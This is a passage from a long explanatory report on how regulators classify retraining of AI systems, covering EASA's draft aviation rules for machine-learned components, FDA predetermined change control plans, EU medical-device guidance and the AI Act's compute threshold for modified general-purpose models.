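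However, the FAA has completed a related reform. Its new requirements for system safety assessments took effect on 26 September 2024, according to the WTO's *Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the agency to speed up this work, which dated back to recommendations from 2001.

In Europe, EASA's *Regular update of Commission Regulation (EU) No 748/2012* (2024) proposed three of the working group's amendments to point 21.A.101. One would let a manufacturer use earlier standards only if the resulting certification basis is adequate. Another would split the criterion on general configuration and principles of construction into two. EASA considered all three uncontroversial and consistent with current practice. They would make the rule clearer but would not require a manufacturer to reopen a safety assessment when it revises a function during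 testing.

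## Machine-learned components in aircraft: EASA's proposed rules

When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, its engineers chose the new values and knew what each one did. A neural network's weights come from training, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them how the component will behave. EASA is therefore drafting separate rules for machine learning in aviation. Under its approach, an approved model does not learn in operation. The manufacturer may retrain it on the ground, but has to introduce the new version through a controlled change process. EASA's explanations of the draft do not classify such a change as minor or major, so for now it has to be classified under the existing rules.

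### Where the drafts stand

EASA is writing the rules in two stages under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It published the first draft, NPA 2025-07 (a "notice of proposed amendment"), on 10 November 2025. This draft contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second is to add them to the rules for particular fields of aviation. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations EASA intends to amend. They include Regulation 748/2012, which contains the rules on minor, major and significant changes, so the second draft would be the natural place to classify retraining.

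Neither draft is close to becoming law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the consultation on the first closed in March 2026 and that by 10 September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second draft. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists no final decision on RMT.0742 for the year. It does include a new task to amend the changed product rule, so the method of classifying changes may change before the AI rules are finished.

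Most of the ideas come from EASA's non-binding concept papers. The agency published Issue 01 in December 2021 and Issue 02 in March 2024, and it based RMT.0742 on Issue 02. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August, and in September the agency still described Issue 03 as proposed.

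Manufacturers are going ahead before the rules are final, and EASA can already refer to the concept papers in individual certification projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the agency was working on several such projects. Guillaume Soudain, the head of its AI programme, thought that EASA might certify a system for detecting other aircraft early in 2026 and then continuously assess its safety in service.

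### AI levels and software levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. The current scheme, which EASA (2026) set out for a conference of aviation authorities in September, has four levels:

| AI level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It analyses information without direct contact with a user or a link to a decision | A program that sorts sensor data in the background |
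| 1 | It assists a person, who makes the decisions | A camera system that points out nearby aircraft to the pilot |
| 2 | It can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it | A system that steers the aircraft along the taxiway while the pilot watches |
| 3 | It acts with little or no human intervention | A cargo drone that chooses its own landing site |

The general specifications in NPA 2025-07 cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems before 2035.

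The numbered levels describe authority, and the lettered software levels, A to E, describe how serious a failure would be. A Level 1 system can still be dangerous if the pilot relies on it, so EASA limits both in Issue 02. It will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at software level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA says it set these limits because accepted methods for meeting the hardest requirements do not exist yet.

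The limits keep learned components out of functions like MCAS, as long as the manufacturer rates the function correctly. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS as hazardous, which corresponds to level B, so Issue 02 would have barred it from using a neural network for MCAS. If Boeing had rated the hazard one step too low, the limits would not have ruled out a neural network.

### The operational design domain

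In ordinary aviation software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, but a neural network has no line of code for "recognise a glider against a cloud". EASA's substitute is a precise description of the conditions in which the component has to work. It calls these conditions the operational domain for the whole system and the operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the proposed Issue 03, EASA regards the two domains as a "proxy" for traceability.

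The ODD for the camera system might cover daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, and aircraft between 500 metres and three kilometres away. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls the ODD crucial to the developer's argument that the model is safe, because it guides the selection, collection and preparation of the data. If the training images show hardly any aircraft against snow, the manufacturer has to collect more such images or exclude snow-covered ground from the ODD.

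Like the list of type features for a car, the operational design domain (ODD) gives everyone a written baseline for a learned component. If the approved ODD covers only daylight, a manufacturer that adds night-time images to the training data so that pilots can use the system after dark has clearly gone beyond what EASA approved. But the ODD describes operating conditions, not performance, so a retrained model can have the same ODD and still perform worse.

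The AI Act's "intended purpose" is usually much vaguer. The provider of the hiring software could write an ODD listing the occupations, countries, languages and document formats it had tested the software for. That would make it easier to recognise when retraining was meant to extend the software's use.

### Learning assurance from requirements to the deployed model

Aviation software normally goes through "development assurance", a series of planned checks that link requirements, code and tests. EASA proposes to extend this with "learning assurance", which it defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust.

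The contents of Issue 01 and the diagram in EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report with the Swiss company Daedalean, give the sequence. For the camera system it would look roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer derives requirements for the model from those for the system. It might require the model to find 99.9% of the aircraft that appear within the ODD.
2. It collects, labels and checks the images, and divides them into independent sets for training, validation and testing.
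3. It chooses the structure of the model and the training method, trains the model, and uses the validation images to compare different settings.
4. It verifies the trained model on test images that played no part in training.
5. It converts the model so that it runs on the aircraft's own computer.
6. It verifies the converted model and integrates it into the system.
7. It checks the data and the learning process independently, and confirms that the component meets the original requirements.

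EASA draws this sequence as a W. The usual diagram for aviation software is a V, in which the developer works down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. The middle peak of the W is the verification of the trained model in step 4, before it is installed on the aircraft's computer. Developers must test the model again after that because they train it on powerful machines and then often simplify its arithmetic for a small onboard processor, which can slightly change its answers.

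Some established software tests are of little use for machine-learned components. One common test measures how much of the code has been run during testing. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, so running all of its code requires many tests. A typical neural network carries out nearly the same calculations for every image, so a single image can run all of its code. The case for approving the component therefore depends more on the data.

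Configuration management, the practice of recording the exact version of everything that went into a product, has to cover the data too. As EASA told the September conference, a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. A hash value like those in UN Regulation 156 would identify the approved weights, but would not show how they were produced. To trace that, the manufacturer also needs the version of the dataset and its labels, the training code and the settings. If someone discovers that 400 images of gliders carry the wrong label, a manufacturer with complete records can find every model that learned from them.

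### What retraining requires the manufacturer to repeat

EASA told Halldale that continuous or online learning is not permitted in certified environments "at this stage". It expects learning to happen offline and updates to go through controlled and documented change processes. Organisations also have to define performance indicators and monitor the system in service to notice when its performance drifts.

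This is stricter than the AI Act, which allows systems to keep learning after sale. It also gives each new version of an aircraft component a release date that a duty can be tied to. The hiring software that its provider retrains each January would fit the aviation model well.

The order of the learning assurance process largely determines which steps a manufacturer must repeat, although EASA's statement does not list them. Suppose the camera system misses too many gliders, which are already within its ODD, and the manufacturer adds 20,000 images of gliders. The requirements, the ODD and the structure of the model can stay the same. The manufacturer has to check the new images and, because training may alter every weight, repeat everything from training onwards. It must test the new model on powered aircraft as well as gliders, since getting better at detecting gliders may make the model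 worse at detecting powered aircraft.

Evidence about the rest of the aircraft is easier to keep. EASA treats the model and the software immediately around it as a bounded unit, the "AI/ML constituent". If this unit keeps the same connections and meets the same requirements, the tests of the camera housing and the cockpit display should remain valid. The 737 MAX accidents are a reason for some caution, however. If a manufacturer had tuned the warning system to the old model's typical errors, a new model with different errors could cause problems in the warning system even though nobody had changed it.

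A manufacturer that often retrains its model also needs a steady supply of new test images. EASA requires independence between data sets, so the manufacturer cannot add the missed gliders to the training set and keep using them as a test. Even images that never enter the training set lose some of their value as evidence when the manufacturer reuses them. If a model misses one aircraft in 1,000, the chance that it gets through 3,000 independent test encounters without a miss is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a perfect result would be fairly good evidence that a model is better than that. But if the manufacturer trains 20 such models, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

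The proposed Issue 03 may help with this. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to collect data. A manufacturer could run the retrained model beside the approved one without showing its warnings to the pilot, then examine every encounter where the two disagreed.

### Is retraining minor or major?

A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. EASA's guidance adds criteria for software, but these were written for conventional programs and fit neural networks badly.

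Nearly any change to the code of level A or B software is major, but EASA will not initially accept learned components at those levels. At level C, a change is major if it alters the executable code "deeply". Retraining may replace only the weights and leave the code unchanged, so it seems not to be a deep change, even though the weights determine what the component does and retraining can replace all of them. At level D, the software criteria do not apply, and only the general test remains.

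EASA's general conditions are more helpful. Two of them would probably make the first retraining of a certified model a major change. One covers methods new to the agency, which would include those of learning assurance. The other covers changes that need a large amount of new evidence, as retraining would because most of the earlier test results describe the old weights. Extending the ODD to night flights would be major for another reason as well if it altered the operating limitations.

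Later retrainings could be classified as minor changes. If EASA had accepted the manufacturer's procedure for retraining the camera system, and the fifth version met the same requirements within the same ODD, the manufacturer could argue that the new weights had no appreciable effect. It could then classify and approve the change itself, provided it had the necessary approval as a design organisation. This would make frequent updates practical, but EASA would no longer check each one in advance.

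Retraining a traffic-warning system is unlikely to count as a significant change, because significance depends on the effect on the whole aircraft, and a better warning doesn't alter the aircraft's configuration or the main assumptions behind its certification. Retraining would be more likely to count as significant if the airline wanted to rely on the retrained system to fly with one pilot instead of two.

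Under another idea in the proposed Issue 03, EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall, though not for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 02 allowed no such reduction for items within a learned component. Such a reduction could complicate the classification, because a retrained version that no longer provided the benefit would lose the justification for the lower level. Under the existing guidance, moving software from level D up to level C is a major change, even if the manufacturer has altered very little.

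### The link to the AI Act

EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which sets the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 108 requires the Commission to take these into account in aviation rules. A presentation by EASA's David Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, links the concept paper's ethical objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, to the Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight.

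EASA can keep its own classes of change because Section 2 does not include the rule on substantial modification. That seems sensible, since an aircraft manufacturer would otherwise have to classify the same retraining under two sets of definitions.

The proposed Issue 03 fits the Act less well for highly autonomous systems. It includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent technical system takes over the human supervisor's role. According to the essay on Issue 03, this is meant to satisfy Article 14 of the Act. But Article 14 requires that natural persons can effectively oversee a high-risk system, and it is hard to see how a second machine meets that requirement by itself.

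### Objections on feasibility and cost

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants EASA to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks. EASA accepts in Issue 02 that it may not always be possible to open the black box, so it limits how critical the component may be and requires other measures, such as monitoring, against the remaining risk. This approach is reasonable for a system that points out traffic to a pilot who is also looking out of the window, but would be much less convincing for one that controls the aircraft.

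Werner notes that EASA sets objectives without prescribing the tools or processes for meeting them, so each developer has to work out its own. The agency admits in Issue 02 that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives. It has funded research into methods for assessing how well models generalise and whether data are complete, and it allows for industry standards. Until these methods and standards exist, two manufacturers could retrain similar models and present quite different evidence.

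There is little public information about cost. EASA planned only a "light" impact assessment for RMT.0742. Its general reply is proportionality, under which low-risk systems need less evidence and can reach the market sooner. The agency also told the September conference that an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped develop the draft included Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the FAA.

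For retraining, the work of approving each update matters more than the work of the first approval. If every new version of the camera system had to be approved as a major change and tested for several months, the manufacturer would probably save up its improvements and release them once a year. In the meantime, pilots would fly with a system that has known weaknesses. EASA could reduce this work by approving the retraining procedure, the test data and the required results together with the first model.

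## Medical devices: approving planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves retraining procedures together with the first model. For example, a company that makes software for reading lung scans can submit a plan for changing it, and if the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company may release the planned versions without seeking approval again. This is a closer precedent for the AI Act than vehicle or aircraft law, because the FDA developed it with retrained models in mind. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls the underlying difficulty "the update problem": regulators of medicine wrote their rules for products that do not change, such as drugs.

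### What a change control plan contains

American law normally requires a new submission to the FDA if a change could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a device. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that follow an authorised "predetermined change control plan". The agency's current advice is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it issued in August 2025 to replace a version from December 2024. A plan has the same three parts in both versions, and the FDA describes them in detail in the earlier one:

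- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should reach. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device and whether all devices will receive the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes acceptance criteria, and rules for keeping the test data separate from the training data.
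- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how one change affects another, and describes the cumulative effect of making all of them.

Under the protocol, the manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The AI Act doesn't specify which baseline to use. Using both is a good solution, because comparing with the original reveals small losses in performance that have accumulated, while comparing with the last version reveals any sudden drop.

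If a new version misses the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release that version. It may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, selling the device is generally unlawful, and the FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop sales.

The plan cannot change the device's intended use. The simplest case is retraining on new data from the same patient population, with the same type of input. The FDA will also consider plans for models that update themselves automatically, which EASA does not currently allow in aircraft. In practice, manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring adaptive medical AI.

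### A lung-scan system and its second version

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) studied the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Several of them work for IMVARIA, the manufacturer.

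The first version used only CT scans. For the second, IMVARIA added a neural network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined the outputs of the old and new networks. It trained the new network on the same group of patients as the old one. The plan therefore allowed changes to the model's inputs and structure, not only a refit of its weights. If a patient's additional data are missing, the software uses the first version.

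IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of these 83 that the software detected, and specificity is the share of the other 217 that it correctly classified as not having the disease.

| | Minimum | Largest loss allowed | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | More than 30% | 10 points | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
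| Specificity | More than 80% | 10 points | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

The second version passed, although the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The company had to show with statistical confidence that any true loss was smaller than the permitted ten points. It also had to show, at the usual 5% level, that the true sensitivity exceeded the 30% minimum, which required the software to detect about 33 of the 83 patients, or 40%. The first version detected 34, so the second could have detected only about one fewer and still passed.

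The plan was fairly narrow. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention that isolating the effect of each added variable would require models other than the two versions the plan specifies. A version that added only the patient's age would apparently need separate authorisation. So would a version for diagnosing a different disease, because it would change the intended use.

Because both versions were tested on the same patients, any difference in the results must come from the software. But the study is not a new independent test, as its authors acknowledge, and data from the 300 patients would become weaker evidence if the company reused it for every future version. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions detected only 11.8% of those with the disease, a weakness that does not show in the overall figures.

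### Changes that fall outside a plan

Some of the FDA's hypothetical examples show how a retrained model can fall outside the plan even when it has no technical fault. In one, a manufacturer of intensive-care software plans to retrain its model to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer can release the new version if it produces fewer false alarms and remains nearly as sensitive as the original to the onset of a patient's deterioration. If the retrained model also turns out to predict deterioration before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

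In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a group of patients named in its plan. During testing, it has to change the reference standard, which is the set of "correct" answers it measures the model against. It therefore needs a new submission, even though it had planned the retraining. Similarly, the provider of the hiring software might plan to compare its rankings with the independent judgement of three recruiters. If it compared them with past hiring decisions instead, it would no longer be following its plan, even if the results were good.

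### How many manufacturers use plans

Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) came with a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. These figures may understate interest in plans, because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December. But in a research letter reported in May 2026 (Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*), Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers of such devices do not use plans, which they called a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

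These counts do not show why some manufacturers go without a plan, or how specific the authorised plans are. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models, and others may find a plan too much work or too restrictive. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. In 2024, fewer than half of the summaries reported any information on the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data. With so little information, outsiders could hardly judge whether a plan protects a particular group of patients from a bad update.

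### The European guidance on significant changes

In the EU, analysts of the AI Act more often cite *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (MDCG 2020-3 Rev. 1, 2023), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of member-state representatives. CERRE recommends the guidance as a model because it combines a flowchart with examples of software changes that count as significant and examples that don't.

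MDCG originally wrote the guidance only for the transition from the EU's old medical device directives to a stricter regulation. During the transition, manufacturers could continue selling devices with certificates under the old directives, as long as they did not significantly change the design or intended purpose. MDCG wanted to help them tell which changes were significant. A manufacturer that makes such a change can no longer use the transitional period and has to have the device assessed under the new regulation.

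The manufacturer uses the flowchart to identify what kind of change it is making, for example to the device's purpose, design, sterilisation method or software, and then to decide whether the change affects safety or performance. If it does, the change is significant. If not, the manufacturer keeps the old certificate and records its reasons. For software, new clinical functions and major algorithm updates that affect clinical output are normally significant, while a security patch that adds no functions is not.

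Retraining a diagnostic model would often count as a significant change under this approach, because retraining is usually meant to change the clinical output. But "major" is as open to interpretation as the AI Act's "affected". A manufacturer could argue that new weights that alter one diagnosis in a thousand are a minor update, and the examples would not settle the matter.

The guidance was revised only slightly in 2023. One change listed by the Romanian regulator ANMDMR (2023) concerns modifications that a manufacturer makes to comply with other EU laws. The guidance covers these only if they do not worsen the device's balance of benefits and risks. Its authority is limited. MDCG stated on the cover of the first version that the guidance is not a Commission document and does not represent the Commission's official position.

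The guidance is a better precedent for the AI Act's grace period than for its rule on new conformity assessments. "Significant changes" in design also end the AI Act's grace period, so the provider of an older AI system faces nearly the same question as the maker of an older medical device. Both have the same reason to avoid changing the product.

### Comparison with the AI Act's planned changes

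*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that the United States leaves sector agencies such as the FDA to regulate continual learning, whereas the EU addresses it in the AI Act. The Act's Article 43(4) exemption for pre-determined changes resembles the American plan much more than the MDCG flowchart.

| | FDA plan | MDCG 2020-3 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
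| When is a change classified? | Before the manufacturer makes it | When the manufacturer proposes it | In the initial assessment, if the provider planned it |
| Who examines the plan? | The FDA | There is no plan to examine | The provider, or a notified body where one is involved |
| Does it cover offline retraining? | Yes | Yes, as a software change | Probably, if the provider planned it |
| What happens if a change is outside the limits? | The manufacturer usually needs a new submission | The device has to meet the new regulation | The provider needs a new assessment if compliance or the purpose is affected |

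The most important difference is who examines the plan. The FDA decides whether the proposed tests are good enough and may authorise a device without its plan if problems with the plan remain. A notified body could play a similar role for a medical device under the AI Act. But the provider of the hiring software writes and assesses its own plan.

The American rules are also stricter about purpose, because the FDA would not accept a plan that changes a device's intended purpose. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes without distinguishing between changes to performance and changes to the intended purpose. Read literally, it would allow the provider of the hiring software to plan an extension to university admissions and avoid a new assessment later. The Commission could usefully rule this out in its guidelines.

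Both systems set the limits on a change before anyone makes it. A provider that sets its limit after retraining already knows the result, so it has a strong incentive to call a three-point loss acceptable. If it had set a two-point limit a year earlier, it would have to withhold the new version or go through a new assessment. Setting the limit in advance also gives engineers a target and inspectors a written figure to compare with the result.

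### Plans that are too broad or too narrow

A manufacturer could write a plan so broad that reviewing it would check very little. If the plan for the hiring software permitted any new data and any model structure, an assessor would be approving products that nobody had described. To prevent this, the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. More comprehensive testing can support a broader plan. This approach works if a critical reviewer reads the plan, but it protects much less where the provider reviews its own plan.

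An assessor could also ask for evidence about the retraining procedure. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that one saved version of a model does not describe the next, so the accuracy a provider declares for a retrained system should describe the whole training procedure. Neither the FDA nor the AI Act explicitly requires evidence of how often a procedure produces a bad model. The provider of the hiring software could estimate this by running its procedure ten times on different samples of old applications. If three of the ten models exceeded the two-point limit, the assessor would know that the procedure was unreliable, even if the model on sale was good.

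A narrow plan is easier to review but soon becomes outdated. IMVARIA may want to add a blood test to Fibresolve next year, or a better kind of network may appear. The manufacturer then has to ask the FDA to authorise an amended plan. The agency says that it will concentrate on what has changed and that manufacturers can refer to their earlier submissions for the rest. An amendment therefore takes less work than starting again, but the manufacturer still has to wait. Making the first plan vaguer to avoid that wait would be a mistake, because the FDA can only assess a change in advance if it knows what the change is.

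### What acceptance tests can miss

Even a well-written plan protects only against the problems its tests measure. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates how risky an operation will be, and its provider retrains it under a plan declared in advance. The system becomes more accurate for elderly patients and passes every test. But a second system uses the risk score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how quickly to raise an alarm on the ward. Both were validated with the old scores, so they may now perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

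The FDA requires manufacturers to consider how a change affects the device's other functions, but not how it affects other companies' products. It also expects them to tell users about changes in performance and to monitor the device after an update. A hospital that receives such a notice can at least retest the connected systems. Monitoring is less reliable for detecting slow deterioration. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event.

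The tests may also be poor, especially for systems that produce text. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for these automated judges. A manufacturer could therefore select the version that the judge scores highest, then use the same judge's scores to show that it is better. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any change selected this way. Similarly, experienced recruiters could check a sample of the hiring software's new rankings without knowing which version produced them.

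## General-purpose models: the one-third compute threshold and measures of behavioural change

The FDA can compare a retrained medical device with the version it authorised. General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, have no authorised version because the AI Act does not require a conformity assessment for them. The legal question is instead when a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission considers that this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but experiments have shown that far smaller modifications can change a model's behaviour.

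### Duties without an assessment

Chapter V of the AI Act imposes continuing duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build products on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

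The rule on substantial modification would be hard to transfer to these models. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually lack the reference point that an initial conformity assessment provides. The models also have no intended purpose that a modification could change, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, observe. (A company that builds hiring software on such a model still has to assess the software as a high-risk system.)

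The original provider can change its own model as often as it likes without creating a new one. The European Commission (2025) considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that builds its general capabilities and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. That first run resembles the body structure that defines a type of car, since the manufacturer can change a lot about the car without creating a new type. But a carmaker must report changes to an authority, while the provider of a general-purpose model mainly has to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess the risks.

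### When a modifier becomes a provider

According to a recital of the AI Act, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the result only if the modification significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, meaning the number of operations.

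The Commission expects a modification this large to change the model significantly and to involve a large amount of new data, which matters for copyright. If the model has systemic risk, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the modification will change that risk. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would be easier to cross with a large model than with a small one.

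The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute is not the only criterion, so a modification below the threshold could still make a company a provider. In its FAQ, however, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It is therefore unlikely, for now, to treat a company well below the threshold as a provider.

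It can also be unclear who has modified a model. Many customers fine-tune through an online interface, supplying the data while the developer keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and says control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Working out the threshold

Suppose a developer trained a language model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The figure would fit a model with 70 billion weights and 7 trillion tokens of training text:

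6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

The threshold is a third of this, or 10²⁴ operations. A legal publisher then fine-tunes the model on 14 billion tokens of court judgments, about as much text as 100,000 books. This takes 6 × 10²¹ operations:

(6 × 10²¹) ÷ (3 × 10²⁴) = 0.002 = 0.2%

The publisher has used 0.2% of the original compute, or 0.6% of the threshold. It would have to do the same amount of training about 167 times to reach the threshold of 10²⁴.

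If the publisher does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The publisher's model is in the second group, so its threshold would be 30 times lower than if it knew the original figure. Its fine-tune would still fall below the threshold, but a fine-tune six times as large would not. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask the developer for the original figure. The Commission's list of information that developers must give to companies building on their models does not include it.

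The Commission's consultation draft set a much lower threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The publisher's fine-tune would have exceeded it. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the final criterion now. It describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking, since companies may use more compute for modifications in future.

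The guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications count together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total of the compute they use, because the Commission adds up compute when it calculates how much went into training a model. Aviation authorities would very likely count the modifications together, since they already add up successive increases in an aircraft's weight.

### What the new provider has to do

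If the publisher exceeded the threshold, it would have a provider's duties only for its modification. It would have to document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data, but it would not have to describe the original 7 trillion tokens. A modifier based outside the EU would also need an authorised representative in the EU.

This division of responsibility resembles aviation's supplemental type certificate, and it is fairer than the AI Act's own rule for high-risk systems.

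Modifiers of models with systemic risk have much more to do. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security. The modifier may argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence and cannot rely on safety measures it has taken or plans to take. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

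Below the threshold, it is less clear who has to document the modification. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the modifier has no legal duty to tell the original provider what it changed, so Orrick recommends that developers require this by contract. This works for paying customers, but is harder to reconcile with a free and open-source licence, which must allow anyone to modify the model.

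### Measuring the change in behaviour

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, commissioned Pacchiardi and colleagues, who are outside experts, to study a different basis for deciding when a modified model is new. They propose either measuring the change in behaviour directly or predicting it from features of the modification, such as the compute it used.

Their preferred direct measure compares capability profiles. An evaluator tests both models on tasks of graded difficulty and gives each a level in four cognitive domains. The distance between the models is the sum of the differences:

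d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

C is a level before the modification and C′ is the same level afterwards. If one level rises from 3.0 to 3.4, another falls from 3.5 to 3.3 and the other two stay the same, the distance is 0.6. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up. Ten fine-tunes that each lower one level by 0.1 give a total distance of 1.0, so the measure would suit a rule on accumulated changes.

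The other direct measure compares answers to individual questions. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means that the models always give the same answer, and 0 means that they agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose the old and new versions each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree on about 65% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2² ÷ 3). If the two versions agree on 900, or 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ 0.35, or about 0.71. The new version could get up to 50 questions wrong that the old one got right, and their capability profiles could still be identical.

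The study favours profiles because general-purpose models are meant to handle many kinds of tasks, and a comparison of answers depends heavily on which questions the evaluator chooses. For the hiring software, individual answers would be more informative, because a rejected applicant is not helped by software that ranks as well as before on average.

Predicting the change from the modification itself would be faster and cheaper. Possible indicators include cost, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change to the weights, but each has gaps. For example, compute does not capture quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and may make the model worse. Adding skills or knowledge to a model is also much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

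Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend experiments that apply one method of modification at different strengths to several models and measure the change in their profiles. An indicator such as compute would get a threshold only if it predicted that change well. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not run these experiments, and they proposed no numerical thresholds, which they regard as a policy choice. The Commission says it based its one-third threshold on an expectation about the effects of modifications that meet it.

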